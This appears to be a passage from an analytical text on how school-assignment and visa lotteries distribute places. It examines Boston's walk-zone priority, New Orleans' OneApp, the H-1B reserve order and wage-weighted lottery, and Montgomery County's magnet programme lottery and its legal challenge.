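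In January 2012 Boston's mayor, Thomas Menino, called for a new system, "one that puts priority on children attending schools closer to their homes". The year-long debate that followed involved more than 70 public meetings and over 3,000 parents. The school district proposed five plans that would have let families choose from fewer schools, so that local children would face less competition from outside. Critics objected that families in poor neighbourhoods would lose access to good schools.

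For most of that year, neither side knew that the existing priority had little effect. Some supporters of neighbourhood schools suspected that something was wrong but couldn't say what. Researchers then explained the cause by presenting the findings on processing order to the mayor's advisory committee. The district's staff immediately recommended the halfway order, with the open seats in the middle, partly because a second lottery would have been hard to explain.

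Both sides used the research. Supporters of neighbourhood schools said the city had wrongly kept hundreds of children out of schools near their homes, and that only a new order would honour the 1999 policy. The Metropolitan Area Planning Council, a regional agency that supported choice, fought to keep the old order, arguing that any extra advantage for local children would do most harm to Black and Hispanic pupils, who depended more on schools outside their walk zones. According to Dur and colleagues, the more sophisticated supporters of choice also liked the symbolism of the 50-50 split, because it looked like a concession to the other side without really being one.

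In March 2013, Superintendent Carol Johnson rejected both the old order and the compromise order. She said that walk-zone priority did not help children attend schools closer to home, and that the new system had to be honest and transparent from the start. The district then abolished the priority for elementary and middle schools. For the time being, it kept the 50-50 split and the old order for ninth grade, where pupils could apply to schools across the city.

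Whether the old rule was biased against local children depends on the comparison. They did no worse than under a plain lottery, but over four years 640 fewer K1 children got a school in their walk zone than if the open seats had been filled first. The wording of the 1999 policy partly allowed for this result, since it described the second half of the seats as "open to students outside of the walk zone". But nobody seems to have chosen the order for that reason, or to have understood its effect. A city can reasonably give local children a small advantage or none, as long as it doesn't tell them they have a large one.

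Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sonmez (2020), in *Reversing Reserves*, asked 1,013 members of a US survey panel to choose between reserve systems and found that this kind of misunderstanding is widespread. It can lead people to support policies that do little for them. The stakes can also be higher than in school choice, as in the US lottery for skilled-worker visas.

Boston's school assignment system still used geography after 2013. The district replaced the old zones with a menu of schools for each home address, much shorter than the list families could choose from before. A menu is stricter than a priority in one way, because children can't apply to schools that aren't on it, whereas those living outside a school's walk zone could still win an open seat there.

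### The same first choice in New Orleans

New Orleans went further than Boston in separating school assignment from home address. Brookings' *Education System After Hurricane Katrina* (2025) explains that officials removed attendance boundaries after the 2005 storm so that families returning to any part of the city could use the schools that had reopened. By 2019 every public school in New Orleans was a charter school, publicly funded but independently run. Families applied through a central system called OneApp, which used deferred acceptance and let them list up to eight schools.

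Geography returned as a priority under OneApp, which divided the city into seven zones. Most schools gave children from their own zone priority for at least some seats. In *Setting Priorities in School Choice Enrollment Systems*, Valant and Walker (2024) asked whether zone priority and other priorities put Black or poor applicants at a disadvantage, even though the rules never mentioned race and only a few schools gave any priority based on poverty.

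The study mainly covers applications for kindergarten places in 2018–19. The city provided each child's list, priorities and result, along with the capacity of every school. About 80% of Black applicants got their first choice, compared with 60% of white applicants. These figures alone do not show that the system favoured Black children, because Black families more often listed schools that were easy to get into, and many children already had a guaranteed kindergarten seat because they had attended pre-kindergarten at the same school.

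Valant and Walker therefore left out children with guaranteed seats and compared those who had listed the same school first. They used this regression:

Placed = α₀ + α₁ × Black + α₂ × Other race + τ + ε

"Placed" is 1 if the child got the first choice and 0 otherwise. τ has a separate value for each school and grade, which accounts for how hard that school is to get into, and ε is random error. White children are the reference group, so α₁ is the average gap in placement rates between Black and white children competing for the same seats. Only oversubscribed schools with applicants from both groups contribute to this estimate.

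This is close to a direct test of conditional parity, which requires equal chances for applicants who submit identical lists. Under deferred acceptance, the rest of a child's list matters only if her first choice rejects her, so two children who list the same school first differ there only in their priorities and lottery numbers.

The rule failed the test, because Black children were 8.6 percentage points less likely than white children to get a place at the same first-choice school. The gap was 8.3 points at schools rated A or B, the state's top two ratings. Children poor enough to qualify for free school lunches were 5.6 points less likely to get a place than other children, though that gap was smaller and not statistically significant at the top-rated schools.

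The estimates are rough because they come from 1,144 children in a single year. The true gap between Black and white children could plausibly be as small as 2 points or as large as 15. The data on race are also incomplete because OneApp didn't ask about it. Valant and Walker found the race of 67% of applicants in the enrolment files of children who later attended a public school. For nearly all the rest, they used a sibling's race or the most common race among applicants in the neighbourhood.

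Dropping the children with missing records would have created a different error. Suppose 100 Black and 20 white children apply to a school and half of each group gets in. All 50 unsuccessful Black children go to other public schools, but 5 of the 10 unsuccessful white children go to private ones and never appear in the files. The records would then show 10 of 15 white children succeeding, or 67%, although the real rate was 50%. Guessing a child's race from the neighbourhood avoids this error, but the guess is sometimes wrong. In a check on children whose race was known, the method was right 87% of the time overall and 69% of the time for white children.

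Without the guesses, the estimated racial gap was almost the same, at 8.8 points, but with only 614 children it was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. The income gap fell to 4.2 points and could easily have been due to chance. The evidence is therefore fairly good for a racial gap and weaker for an income gap.

### Which priorities caused the gap

Valant and Walker next ran the same regression with each priority as the outcome. Among children who listed the same school first, Black children were 32 percentage points less likely than white children to have geographic priority there, and 37 points less likely at A- and B-rated schools. They were also 9 points less likely to have a sibling at the school. Priorities for poor children and for those with disabilities slightly favoured Black applicants, but few schools used them.

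The pattern reversed for older children. In grades 1 to 8, Black children were 5.3 percentage points more likely than white children to get the same first-choice school, and children who qualified for free lunches were 2.9 percentage points more likely than others. They had no better access to geographic priority than the younger children did. The reversal was probably because most schools gave top priority to children whose current school was closing, ahead of siblings and neighbours. Closures affected Black and poor children most, so this priority helped them most. Kindergarten applicants could not benefit from it because they were not yet in school.

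How New Orleans treats pupils displaced by school closures may soon matter more. Syed (2026), in *More school closures are coming to New Orleans. Parents are anxious*, reports that most of the city's schools don't have enough students, which could lead to further closures.

To test other priorities, Valant and Walker ran a simplified version of the OneApp rule on the real kindergarten lists. The baseline puts children with a guaranteed seat first, then siblings, then children from the school's zone. Most of the alternatives change the priorities that come after guaranteed seats. A minus sign means the disadvantaged group was less likely to get the same first choice.

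| Simulated rule | Black children compared with white | Free-lunch children compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −19.3 points | −1.8 points |
| No geographic priority | −1.4 | −2.2 |
| No sibling priority | −21.3 | −4.2 |
| Lottery only, with no guaranteed seats | +5.5 | +1.9 |
| Disadvantaged children ahead of siblings and neighbours | +24.5 | +33.6 |
| Disadvantaged children behind siblings and neighbours | −2.0 | +15.8 |
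| Baseline with 10% more seats at every school | −21.3 | −4.3 |

Only the gaps larger than 15 points are statistically significant. Removing geographic priority nearly eliminates the racial gap, while removing sibling priority does not reduce it. This is the strongest evidence that geography was the main cause. Adding seats helps both groups but leaves the gap unchanged. A priority for disadvantaged children has a much larger effect when it ranks above the other priorities than when it ranks below them.

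The sizes of these effects are less reliable than their direction. The baseline racial gap is more than twice the gap in the real placements, probably in part because the simplified rule applies geographic priority to every seat, while the real rule often applied it to only some. The baseline also does not reproduce the real income gap, which is another reason to be cautious about that result.

The numbers of children involved were small. In the simulation, about 40 more Black children and about 17 fewer white children would have got their first choice without geographic priority. At A- and B-rated schools, Black children would have gained about 22 places and white children would have lost about 9.

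Most of the inequality between schools arose before the rule ran. On a scale where an A is 4 and an F is 0, white families' first choices had an average rating of 2.90 and Black families' first choices 1.79. After placement, the averages were 2.75 and 1.69, a slightly smaller gap. Valant and Walker conclude that New Orleans could not integrate its schools just by changing priorities.

The difference in requests may not reflect free choice. Some Black families may have left out a good school because they had no way to get their child there, or hadn't heard of it. Priorities can also influence which schools families list, since a parent who lives outside a popular school's zone may not bother to list it. Comparing families with the same first choice misses parents who left out the school they wanted for this reason.

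### Two ideas of fairness

*Designing Better Access to Education* (Akchurin and Chouhy, 2024) examines the conflict over OneApp in New Orleans, drawing on thirty interviews with people involved in the city's school policy, as well as government documents and local news. The experts who built and ran the system saw fairness as applying the same rules to every application. Families and education activists tended to judge the system by whether children were getting into good schools, given a history of racial inequality and the city's unkept promise of access to quality schools for everyone.

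Thirty interviews can't show how common either view was, but the disagreement helps explain why a system meant to make enrolment simpler and fairer lost people's trust. Knowing that the computer followed the rules does little to reassure parents whose children missed out on every good school.

The designers' idea of fairness is close to respecting priorities, while the families' idea is closer to group parity, but with more attention to history and the number of good schools. Valant and Walker's results partly support both sides. The families were right that identical requests did not lead to equal chances. But most of the difference in school ratings was already present in the requests, so an algorithm without priorities would still have disappointed many families.

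### For and against neighbourhood priority

The practical case for neighbourhood priority is that short journeys save time and matter most for young children. Menino complained that a dozen children on one Boston street might attend a dozen different schools, so they couldn't share lifts or study for the same tests, and their parents might never meet. New York City had similar arguments about older pupils. Chalkbeat's *The future of geographic screens for NYC’s high schools* (2021) reports that the city had planned to end geographic priorities for high schools to make admissions fairer and classrooms more diverse. In November 2021 the mayor, Bill de Blasio, said he was reconsidering the plan after an outcry, partly over long commutes.

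The main objection to neighbourhood priority is that it passes housing segregation on to schools. Where the best schools are in expensive neighbourhoods, families who can afford to live there have a better chance of a place. School choice was supposed to weaken the link between where children live and which school they attend. The New Orleans results are good evidence for the objection, because they show that children who wanted the same school had unequal chances of getting in.

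Defenders of neighbourhood priority can reply that the usual American alternative, assigning every child to the local school, is worse because it gives families outside the neighbourhood no chance of a place there. Valant and Walker agree that local assignment would probably make the disparities larger, though harder to measure, since no application would record which families had wanted a different school. This is a fair defence of New Orleans against cities without choice, but a weak one of the priority itself, because a city with central applications can drop the priority and keep everything else.

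Dropping the priority also hurts supporters of neighbourhood schools less than they may fear. Parents who want a short journey can still list nearby schools, and many of them will get in without priority. In Boston's K1 simulations, 46.2% of applicants got a school in their walk zone with no priority, compared with 57.4% when it applied to every seat. In sixth grade the difference was only about 5 points. Still, the 11-point difference in K1 affects many four-year-olds, and it may be larger in neighbourhoods where the only nearby school is very popular.

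The argument about short journeys also supports Boston's walk zones well, but it fits New Orleans poorly, because a zone there covered about a seventh of the city and could include schools far from a child's home. In 2019–20 New Orleans added a narrower priority for children living within half a mile of a school, which is a walkable distance. But Gerry, Balfe and Weixler (2020), in *White and higher income students are more likely to benefit from OneApp’s …*, found that white and better-off kindergarten applicants were more likely to qualify for it at schools in high demand. Weixler told The Lens, a local news site, that it was "kind of a step in the opposite direction" for equal access. The study counted who held the priority, not who got a place because of it, so the effect on admissions could have been small.

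Drawing the zones more tightly therefore doesn't answer the objection. The location of the popular schools matters more. A priority for local children can shorten journeys without favouring one group much if those schools are spread across rich and poor neighbourhoods. But if they are mostly in white or wealthy areas, as the New Orleans figures suggest, the priority gives an extra advantage to families who already have one, and shorter journeys seem a weak reason for that.

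## The US skilled-worker visa lottery

The order in which a rule fills reserved and open places affects who gets thousands of US work visas, and it is also why Boston's neighbourhood priority had almost no effect. In 2019 the government reversed the visa order to favour people with American postgraduate degrees. In 2026 it gave jobs at higher wage levels extra entries in the lottery. The first winners under the 2026 rule were more likely to have American postgraduate degrees, but a $100,000 fee on hiring workers from abroad was probably the main reason.

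The H-1B visa lets US employers temporarily hire foreign workers for jobs that require specialised knowledge and at least a bachelor's degree. The employer applies on the worker's behalf. Congress allows 65,000 new visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with a master's degree or higher from a US institution. A foreign doctorate doesn't qualify a worker for the extra 20,000. Universities and some research organisations are exempt from these limits.

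US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) runs the lottery. Employers submit a short electronic registration for each worker and can file a full petition only if that registration is selected. Until 2024, workers registered by several employers had a better chance of selection. Since then, USCIS has selected from a list of workers instead of a list of registrations.

### Which places to fill first

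The law sets the number of places but doesn't tell USCIS how to fill them. Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez (2025), in *Immigration Lottery Design*, worked out how much difference this makes. Suppose 200,000 people register and half of them have a US advanced degree. From 2008 until the 2019 reform, USCIS filled the reserved places first:

1. A lottery among the 100,000 people with advanced degrees fills the 20,000 reserved places.
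2. The other 80,000 join the 100,000 people without such degrees in a second, independent lottery for the 65,000 open places. They make up 80 of every 180 entrants, so they can expect about 28,900 places.

People with advanced degrees get about 48,900 visas in all. The 2019 reform reversed the order:

1. All 200,000 people compete for the 65,000 open places. Half of the winners, 32,500, have advanced degrees.
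2. The 67,500 people with advanced degrees who lost then compete for the 20,000 reserved places and fill them all.

They now get 52,500 visas. Their chance of a visa rises from 48.9% to 52.5%, and everyone else's falls from 36.1% to 32.5%. If T people register and A of them have advanced degrees, the expected number of visas for the second group is

Reserved places first: 20,000 + 65,000 × (A − 20,000) / (T − 20,000)

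Open places first: 20,000 + 65,000 × A / T.

When USCIS proposed the change, it estimated that up to 5,340 more people with advanced degrees would win visas, an increase of 16%. Pathak and colleagues get almost exactly this number using average application numbers for 2013 to 2017, when 29% of applicants had an advanced degree. With the 2017 figures alone, when 44% had one, the gain is about 4,080, or 9%. Each extra visa for someone with an advanced degree means one fewer for someone without one, so the gain shrinks as applicants without advanced degrees become a smaller share of the total.

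This time the effect was deliberate, as a 2017 executive order had asked for reforms that would steer H-1B visas to the most skilled or highest-paid workers. Pathak and colleagues prove that no other rule would give more visas to people with advanced degrees while meeting three basic conditions: only eligible people may take reserved places, no place may go unused while an eligible person wants it, and nobody may lose a place to someone ranked lower for it.

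### Two larger changes nobody seems to have planned

USCIS has used four rules since Congress created the reserved places in 2004. Pathak and colleagues applied each to the average number of applications for 2013 to 2017.

| Visa years | Order of filling | Ranking of applicants | Visas for people with advanced degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Open places first | One ranking for all places | 38,834 |
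| 2006–2008 | Reserved places first | One ranking for all places | 24,630 |
| 2009–2019 | Reserved places first | Separate lotteries | 33,495 |
| 2020 | Open places first | Separate lotteries | 38,834 |

The generous rule of 2005 was unplanned. The reserved places became available that March, halfway through the fiscal year, after USCIS had given out all 65,000 open places. USCIS could not tell which of those winners had a US advanced degree, so it added 20,000 visas to the 65,000. The next year it followed its own reading of the law and filled the reserved places first, which would give people with advanced degrees about 14,200 fewer visas.

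In those years USCIS ranked petitions mainly by the day they arrived. Employers paid for overnight delivery to be first, and more than 150,000 petitions for the 2008 visas arrived on a single day. USCIS then stopped using arrival dates and held two random lotteries, one for the reserved places and one for the rest. Applicants who missed a reserved place because of a bad number got a new number in the second lottery, as they would have in Boston with a fresh lottery. This gave people with advanced degrees about 8,900 more visas.

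Both changes moved more visas than the 2019 reform, which moved about 5,300. USCIS made them for logistical reasons and with little publicity, and Pathak and colleagues found no sign that it intended to change how many visas went to workers with advanced degrees. In their earlier survey of the American public, about 40% of people chose between reserve systems as if the order in which reserved and open places are filled made no difference.

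The figures compare rules and do not count the visas people received in 2006, when the date an application arrived mattered and the applicants were different. People with US advanced degrees may still have been at a severe disadvantage in practice. In each year from 2006 to 2008, the open places ran out before the reserved ones. Under the rule USCIS said it was using, this implies that they got the 20,000 reserved places and almost none of the other 65,000.

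Congress meant to favour these graduates, so their advantage isn't a bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense. But it is hard to defend letting that advantage change by thousands of visas because of how USCIS sorted incoming post.

### More entries for higher wage levels

Since 27 February 2026, how many times a person enters the lottery has depended on the wage the employer offers. The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) sets out the rule. A government wage survey defines four wage levels for each occupation in each area. A job at level I gets one entry, level II two, level III three and level IV four. The weights apply in the lotteries for both open and reserved places.

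A weighted lottery is a compromise between ranking applicants and treating them all alike, because it lets officials favour some claims without excluding the rest. *Improving on a Lottery* (2025) notes that lotteries are common where claims are only partly comparable, charging a price is impractical or unwelcome, and people need to see the process as fair.

The wage level, which is easily confused with salary, measures how an offer compares with what others earn in the same occupation and area, as in this invented example.

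| Job | Level I starts at | Level II | Level III | Level IV | Salary offered | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer, expensive city | $110,000 | $135,000 | $160,000 | $185,000 | $130,000 | 1 |
| Accountant, small town | $50,000 | $60,000 | $70,000 | $80,000 | $82,000 | 4 |

The accountant earns $48,000 less than the developer but gets four times as many entries. Within an occupation, pay mostly rises with experience, so the rule favours senior people in every field over junior people in the best-paid ones. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, simulations by the Penn Wharton Budget Model put the average salary of new visa holders at about $122,000 under the weighted lottery, and at $167,000 if the government ranked petitions by salary instead.

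Foster Global's *USCIS to Implement a Weighted Selection System for H-1B Cap Petitions* reports a forecast of how the weights would change people's chances compared with an equal lottery. The chance of selection would fall by 48% at level I and rise by 3% at level II, 55% at level III and 107% at level IV. Those figures make a level IV worker almost exactly four times as likely to win as a level I worker. The true ratio must be lower, because a person can win only once and any further winning entries are worthless. If someone with a single entry has a chance p, then in a large lottery someone with k entries has a chance of about

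1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance with one entry | Two entries | Three entries | Four entries | Four entries compared with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 27% | 34% | 3.4 times |
| 20% | 36% | 49% | 59% | 3.0 times |
| 40% | 64% | 78% | 87% | 2.2 times |

The ratio comes close to four only when a very small share of applicants is selected. The weights therefore matter less when fewer people compete for the same number of places, as happened in the rule's first year.

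### What happened in the first weighted lottery

USCIS ran the first weighted lottery in March 2026, for jobs starting that October. The Pioneer's *H-1B visa registrations drop 38.5% in FY 2027* reports that registrations fell from 343,981 to 211,600, and that 17.7% of the winners were at the lowest wage level. The share of winners with a US master's degree or higher rose from 57% to 71.5%, according to USCIS figures in News Times' *38.5% drop in H-1B registrations for FY 2027* (2026).

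The chance of selection must also have risen. Some winners never receive a visa, so USCIS selects more people than there are places. The Institute for Progress puts the number selected at about 120,000 in 2025, or 35% of registrations. If USCIS needed about as many in 2026, it selected around 57% of registrations. SHRM's *USCIS Reaches FY2027 H-1B Visa Cap* (2026) reports that USCIS had enough petitions to fill the cap by 17 July. The agency therefore held no second lottery.

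USCIS took the results as proof that employers could no longer abuse the visa through "mass, low-wage registrations". But besides the new weights, employers had also faced a $100,000 fee since September 2025 for a new H-1B worker who was still abroad. The fee did not apply to people already in the country, who are mostly international students and the most likely to have American degrees.

The fee clearly had a large effect. The Institute for Progress, which opposes a similar fee the government has since proposed, cites official data showing that registrations from the largest employers that rely on hiring abroad fell by 80% to 100%. Prokerala's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026) summarises a Congressional Research Service report, which found that petitions from cap-exempt employers for workers abroad fell by 91% in the fee's first eight months. Those employers never enter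 the lottery, so the weights can't explain that drop.

The two degree figures allow a rough estimate of who stopped registering. Suppose the weights had no effect on the mix of degrees, and winners divided between open and reserved places in the same proportion as the visas. People with US advanced degrees would then have made up about 44% of registrations in 2025 and 63% in 2026. Their numbers would have fallen by only 12%, from about 151,000 to 133,000, while everyone else's fell by 59%, from about 193,000 to 79,000. The fee would probably produce a pattern like this. The weights would be less likely to, because many new master's graduates start at a low wage level, which reduces their chances of selection under the weights.

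The 17.7% figure is even harder to interpret, because a low share among the winners could come from the weights, from a change in who registers, or from both. If 120 of 300 registrations were at the lowest level, an equal lottery would give that level 40% of the places. If 100 of those 120 registrations disappeared, the same lottery would give it 10%, since only 20 of the remaining 200 registrations would be at that level.

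The weights may have changed who registers, because a level I employer pays the same $215 registration fee for a smaller chance. Registrations had also already dropped 27% from the previous year's total of 470,342 (Faegre Drinker, 2025) before the weights or the $100,000 fee began. USCIS could easily publish selection rates for each wage level within a single year, calculated separately for people with and without US advanced degrees. These rates would isolate the effect of the weights much better, because everyone in that year faced the same fee and the same number of competitors.

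Any change to the H-1B system will affect Indians most, since they made up an estimated 71% of approved applicants in recent years. That share alone does not show a disparate impact, because the weights would not change Indians' share of visas if Indian applicants had the same mix of wage levels and degrees as everyone else.

### The case for favouring higher wages

The Department of Homeland Security argues that Congress created the visa to help employers fill highly skilled jobs, and capped it partly because it feared that too much foreign labour would hold down American wages. An equal lottery gives a low-paid worker the same chance as an expert with scarce skills. The department says that weighting the lottery towards higher wages will discourage employers from using the visa for lower-paid jobs and encourage them to offer higher pay, while leaving every wage level some chance.

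The rule compares an offer with local pay in the same occupation, which makes sense if the aim is to stop employers undercutting local workers. It works less well if the aim is to attract the most skilled people, because it can put an experienced worker in an ordinary job ahead of an exceptional graduate in a demanding one.

### Objections from graduates and small employers

The department received nearly 17,000 public comments but did not change the text of the rule. Many objections concerned new graduates, whom the rule puts at a disadvantage because they usually earn less than experienced people in their field. The rule also works against the 2019 reform, because a new graduate of an American master's programme gains a little from the order in which USCIS fills the places but may lose much more by starting at level I.

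Employers can respond by paying more, as the department wants, but a small firm may not have the money. A large company that registers hundreds of people can also predict roughly how many it will get and plan for it, while a start-up with one candidate may get no one. Commenters also noted that start-ups often pay partly in shares, which a rule based on wages may not fully count.

Others warned of harm to rural areas and health care. MU Visa Advisor, an immigration blog, notes that the department refused to exempt health workers or give extra weight to critical sectors. Comparing wages within each area partly protects rural employers, since they don't have to match city salaries, but it doesn't help a rural clinic whose offer is low even by local standards.

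The rule also gives employers a new reason to manipulate their registrations. Commenters pointed out that an employer could reach a higher wage level without paying more by describing a job as a lower-paid occupation or placing it in an area with lower wages. Employers must now state the occupation, wage and location when they register, then support the wage level with evidence in the petition. This should deter outright lies, but many jobs could honestly fit more than one occupation.

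The objection about graduates is the most serious, because the measure the department chose systematically disadvantages them. That objection would be easier to accept if the rule's only stated aim were to protect local wages, because a graduate who earns a normal starting salary isn't necessarily undercutting anyone.

### Lawsuits and a second fee

Before the first weighted lottery, the American Immigration Lawyers Association indicated a lawsuit might be coming, according to Cozen O'Connor's *FY2027 H-1B Lottery Registration Period Announced*. The lottery went ahead, and the main court rulings of 2026 concerned the $100,000 fee instead. On 8 June, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled for 20 states and struck down the fee as an unlawful tax. The government appealed, and its spokesperson said a judge in Washington had upheld a nearly identical order.

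The administration renewed the fee in September (Anderson, 2026, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*). A California judge then threw out the policies that put it into effect because the agencies had not followed the required rulemaking procedure (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*). The fee was still blocked in mid-October.

Two other proposals could change the lottery more than either ruling. In March 2026 the Department of Labor proposed raising the minimum wage for an entry-level H-1B job from about the 17th percentile of comparable local pay to the 34th. Someone offered a wage at the 25th percentile can currently enter the lottery at level I, but under this proposal the employer would have to pay more to hire that person.

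The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes charging $103,265 for every petition under the cap, including those for students already in the country. Ogletree Deakins (2026), a law firm, says the fee could apply from April 2027. The department assumes that employers would still fill all 85,000 places. The Institute for Progress compares five estimates, including its own survey of employers, which suggest that demand would fall by 63% to 91%. By its calculation, a fall of more than 65% from the 2025 level would leave places empty, and four of the five estimates exceed that. If places were left empty, USCIS would not need a lottery, and neither the wage weights nor the order of filling would affect who got a visa.

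## The Montgomery County magnet school lottery and the choice of comparison

Montgomery County, a wealthy suburb of Washington, DC, fills four selective middle school programmes by a lottery among pupils who meet thresholds for grades and test scores. In practice, the test threshold is lower for pupils from poorer schools. A group of mainly Asian American parents says the county designed this rule to reduce Asian American pupils' share of places. That share is far below what it was under older rules, but well above their share of applicants. Two courts ruled against the parents based on the comparison with applicants. In October 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to decide whether such claims should depend on that comparison.

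### How the lottery works

The four are magnet programmes, which take pupils from well beyond the school's own neighbourhood. Takoma Park and Eastern middle schools serve the "Downcounty" half of the district, and Clemente and Martin Luther King Jr. (MLK) serve the "Upcounty" half. In each half, one programme teaches science and mathematics (STEM) and the other humanities. The Fourth Circuit's *Appendix* (2026), which collects the rulings and the parents' complaint, sets out the rule the county has used since the 2021–22 school year.

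1. The county reviews every fifth-grader, whether or not the parents have applied.
2. To qualify, a pupil needs A grades in the relevant subjects, a reading level above their grade in fourth grade, and a score at or above the 85th percentile on a standard test. The test is in mathematics for the STEM programmes and in reading for the humanities ones.
3. The county calculates that percentile by comparing pupils only with others at schools with similar poverty rates. It calls this "local norming".
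4. A lottery puts the qualifying pupils in order, and the county fills each programme from the top. Those who miss out get enriched lessons at their local school.

Local norming greatly affects who qualifies. The *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) from the Association for Education Fairness, the parents' group, cites data that the county released after the case had been dismissed. To enter the lottery, pupils at the schools with the least poverty needed a mathematics score at the 93rd percentile of the whole district, while those at the schools with the most poverty needed only the 60th. The dispute is about who gets into the lottery, since everyone in it has the same chance.

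### What it replaced

Until 2017, the county considered children for its magnet programmes only if their parents applied. In the Downcounty area, about 700 to 800 out of 8,000 children applied in a typical year. Staff chose among the applicants using grades, state tests, teacher recommendations and an aptitude test. In 2013–14, Asian American pupils made up 14.8% of the district and 45.5% of the magnet programmes. Black and Hispanic pupils together made up nearly half of the district and 13.5% of the programmes.

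A consultant's report in 2016 recommended changing the criteria, and in 2018 the county began what it called a field test in the Downcounty programmes. It screened every fifth-grader, dropped teacher recommendations and considered whether a pupil had at least 20 academic peers at their local school. A strong pupil with such a group was less likely to get a magnet place, because the local school could fill an advanced class. In 2019 the county extended the field test to all four programmes and added local norming. The pandemic then made it impractical to hold the aptitude test in person, so the county dropped the test and the peer-group criterion and brought in the lottery.

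The table shows Asian American pupils' share of offers under each system, and their share of the applicant pool in the lottery's first year.

| Programme | Last three years of the old rule | Field test | First lottery, 2021 | Share of applicants, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takoma Park (STEM) | 45.6% | 31.5% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| Eastern (humanities) | 31.4% | 21.8% | 22.3% | 13.2% |
| Clemente (STEM) | 66.0% | 50.6% | 29.3% | 16.5% |
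| MLK (humanities) | 58.2% | 30.3% | 32.0% | 16.5% |

Both sides have misdescribed these changes. The parents told the Supreme Court that the field test cut the Asian American share by half at both Upcounty programmes, but their own complaint shows a drop that large only in the humanities programme. The Montgomery County Board of Education claimed in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that the share rose at two of the four schools between the last field test and the first lottery. According to the trial court's figures, it rose only at MLK, from 24.3% to 32.0%. At Eastern it fell from 23.9% to 22.3%.

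White pupils gained most from the field test at three of the four programmes. Their share of Upcounty humanities offers rose from 18.7% to 34.6%. At Takoma Park, Black pupils' share rose from 8.1% to 13.4% and Hispanic pupils' from 6.1% to 8.8%. White pupils' gains were an odd result if the aim was to make the programmes mirror the district, because white pupils already had almost exactly their proportional share in 2013–14.

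Screening every child can't be the whole reason Asian American offers fell, although the county gave it as the cause. How the county chose among the children must also have mattered, because other groups' offers didn't follow their shares of the pool. At Takoma Park, Hispanic pupils' share of the pool rose from 8.0% in 2017 to 22.7% in 2019, yet their offers fell from 15 to 11. Black pupils' share fell from 23.0% to 19.3%, and their offers rose from 10 to 22.

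### Intent and impact in law

The US Constitution guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws. A rule that never mentions race can violate this guarantee, but disparate impact alone isn't enough. Challengers must also prove intent, meaning that officials adopted the rule at least partly because it would harm a racial group, not merely knowing that it would. If challengers prove both impact and intent, the government must meet "strict scrutiny" by showing that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. Otherwise, the rule needs only a rational link to a legitimate purpose.

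Officials rarely announce a racial motive, so courts look for indirect evidence. In *Arlington Heights* (1977), the Supreme Court listed relevant kinds of evidence, including the history of the decision, the events leading up to it, what officials said, any departure from normal procedure, and the decision's impact. Impact can therefore count as evidence of intent, though challengers must also prove it separately.

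Most of the parents' evidence of intent dates from before the lottery. In 2016 a member of the school board said that creating opportunity should not be "blind and neutral" and called for "controls" so that the programmes would reflect the community. When a student member asked in 2018 about affirmative action, the superintendent replied that the law barred the county from considering race but allowed it to consider poverty. The parents sued over the field test in 2020, and the trial judge, Paula Xinis, let the case go ahead. She found it plausible that the county had a discriminatory motive, because it had set out to increase some groups' share of the places, which necessarily meant reducing the share of others.

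By then the county had replaced the field test with a lottery, and the parents amended their complaint to challenge the lottery instead. The county replied that the lottery was a response to the pandemic, that different officials had designed it, and that the parents could not point to a discriminatory remark by any of them. Xinis agreed and dismissed the case in July 2022.

The pandemic explains why the county dropped an in-person test, and a lottery was a natural replacement because the county already used lotteries for other programmes. The pandemic does not explain why the county kept local norming, which it had introduced in 2019, when the alleged racial motive was still present. But local norming has an obvious non-racial purpose, since a good score from a child at a poor school may indicate more ability than the same score from a child with every advantage.

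Xinis also ruled that the lottery had no disparate impact. In 2021 she had accepted a before-and-after comparison, which the county had barely contested. This time she compared Asian Americans' share of offers with their share of applicants, and their share of offers was higher at all four schools. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, upheld the dismissal in February 2026. It relied on its own ruling in a case from Fairfax County, Virginia, and the parents conceded that they could not show disparate impact under that ruling. The appeals court did not separately examine intent.

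### Three baselines for one result

In an invented example, 1,000 children apply for 100 places, and 400 of them belong to group A. Group A got 50 places under the old rule and gets 42 under the new one. If the school admitted the 100 children with the highest test scores, 55 would come from group A.

| Baseline | Group A's places on that baseline | Actual result of 42 compared with it | What one has to accept to use it |
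|---|---|---|---|
| The old rule | 50 | 8 fewer | The old rule was fair |
| Share of applicants | 40 | 2 more | Applicants from each group have equally strong claims on average |
| Test scores | 55 | 13 fewer | The test puts children in the order in which they deserve places |

The group has lost a sixth of its places, yet its members still succeed slightly more often than other applicants (10.5% against 9.7%). All of these comparisons are arithmetically correct, but the comparison of success rates tests group parity and can't show whether the rule turned away children with stronger claims.

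The Montgomery STEM programmes follow the same pattern, with larger gaps. Asian American pupils received 48 of the 200 offers in 2021, or 24%, down from 48% in 2017, the last year in which both programmes used the old rule. They made up about 14% of the 2021 applicants and about 35% of the fifth-graders who reached the top level in the state mathematics test in 2019.

The old rule is a poor baseline because it left out any child whose parents didn't apply. The applicant pool is also an imperfect baseline, because it depends on whom the county counts as an applicant. When parents had to apply, Asian American children made up 31.7% of Takoma Park's applicants and received 39.2% of its offers. The county now treats every fifth-grader as an applicant, and Asian American children make up 13.2% of that larger pool. They received 20.8% of offers in 2021, which is well above their share of the new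 pool but well below their share of the old one. Counting every child as an applicant could make almost any group that used to apply in large numbers look over-represented.

Even the recent figures may not be comparable. The Asian American share of applicants at Takoma Park fell from 19.2% to 13.2% in two years, although Xinis treated the pool in both years as the whole fifth grade. A school population rarely changes that fast, so the county probably counted the two pools differently.

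Test scores are a better guide to who could do the work, but using them as the baseline treats small score differences as meaningful. The county's staff preferred a lottery partly because many of these differences are not statistically significant. A ranking by score would also leave out grades, which every version of the rule has used.

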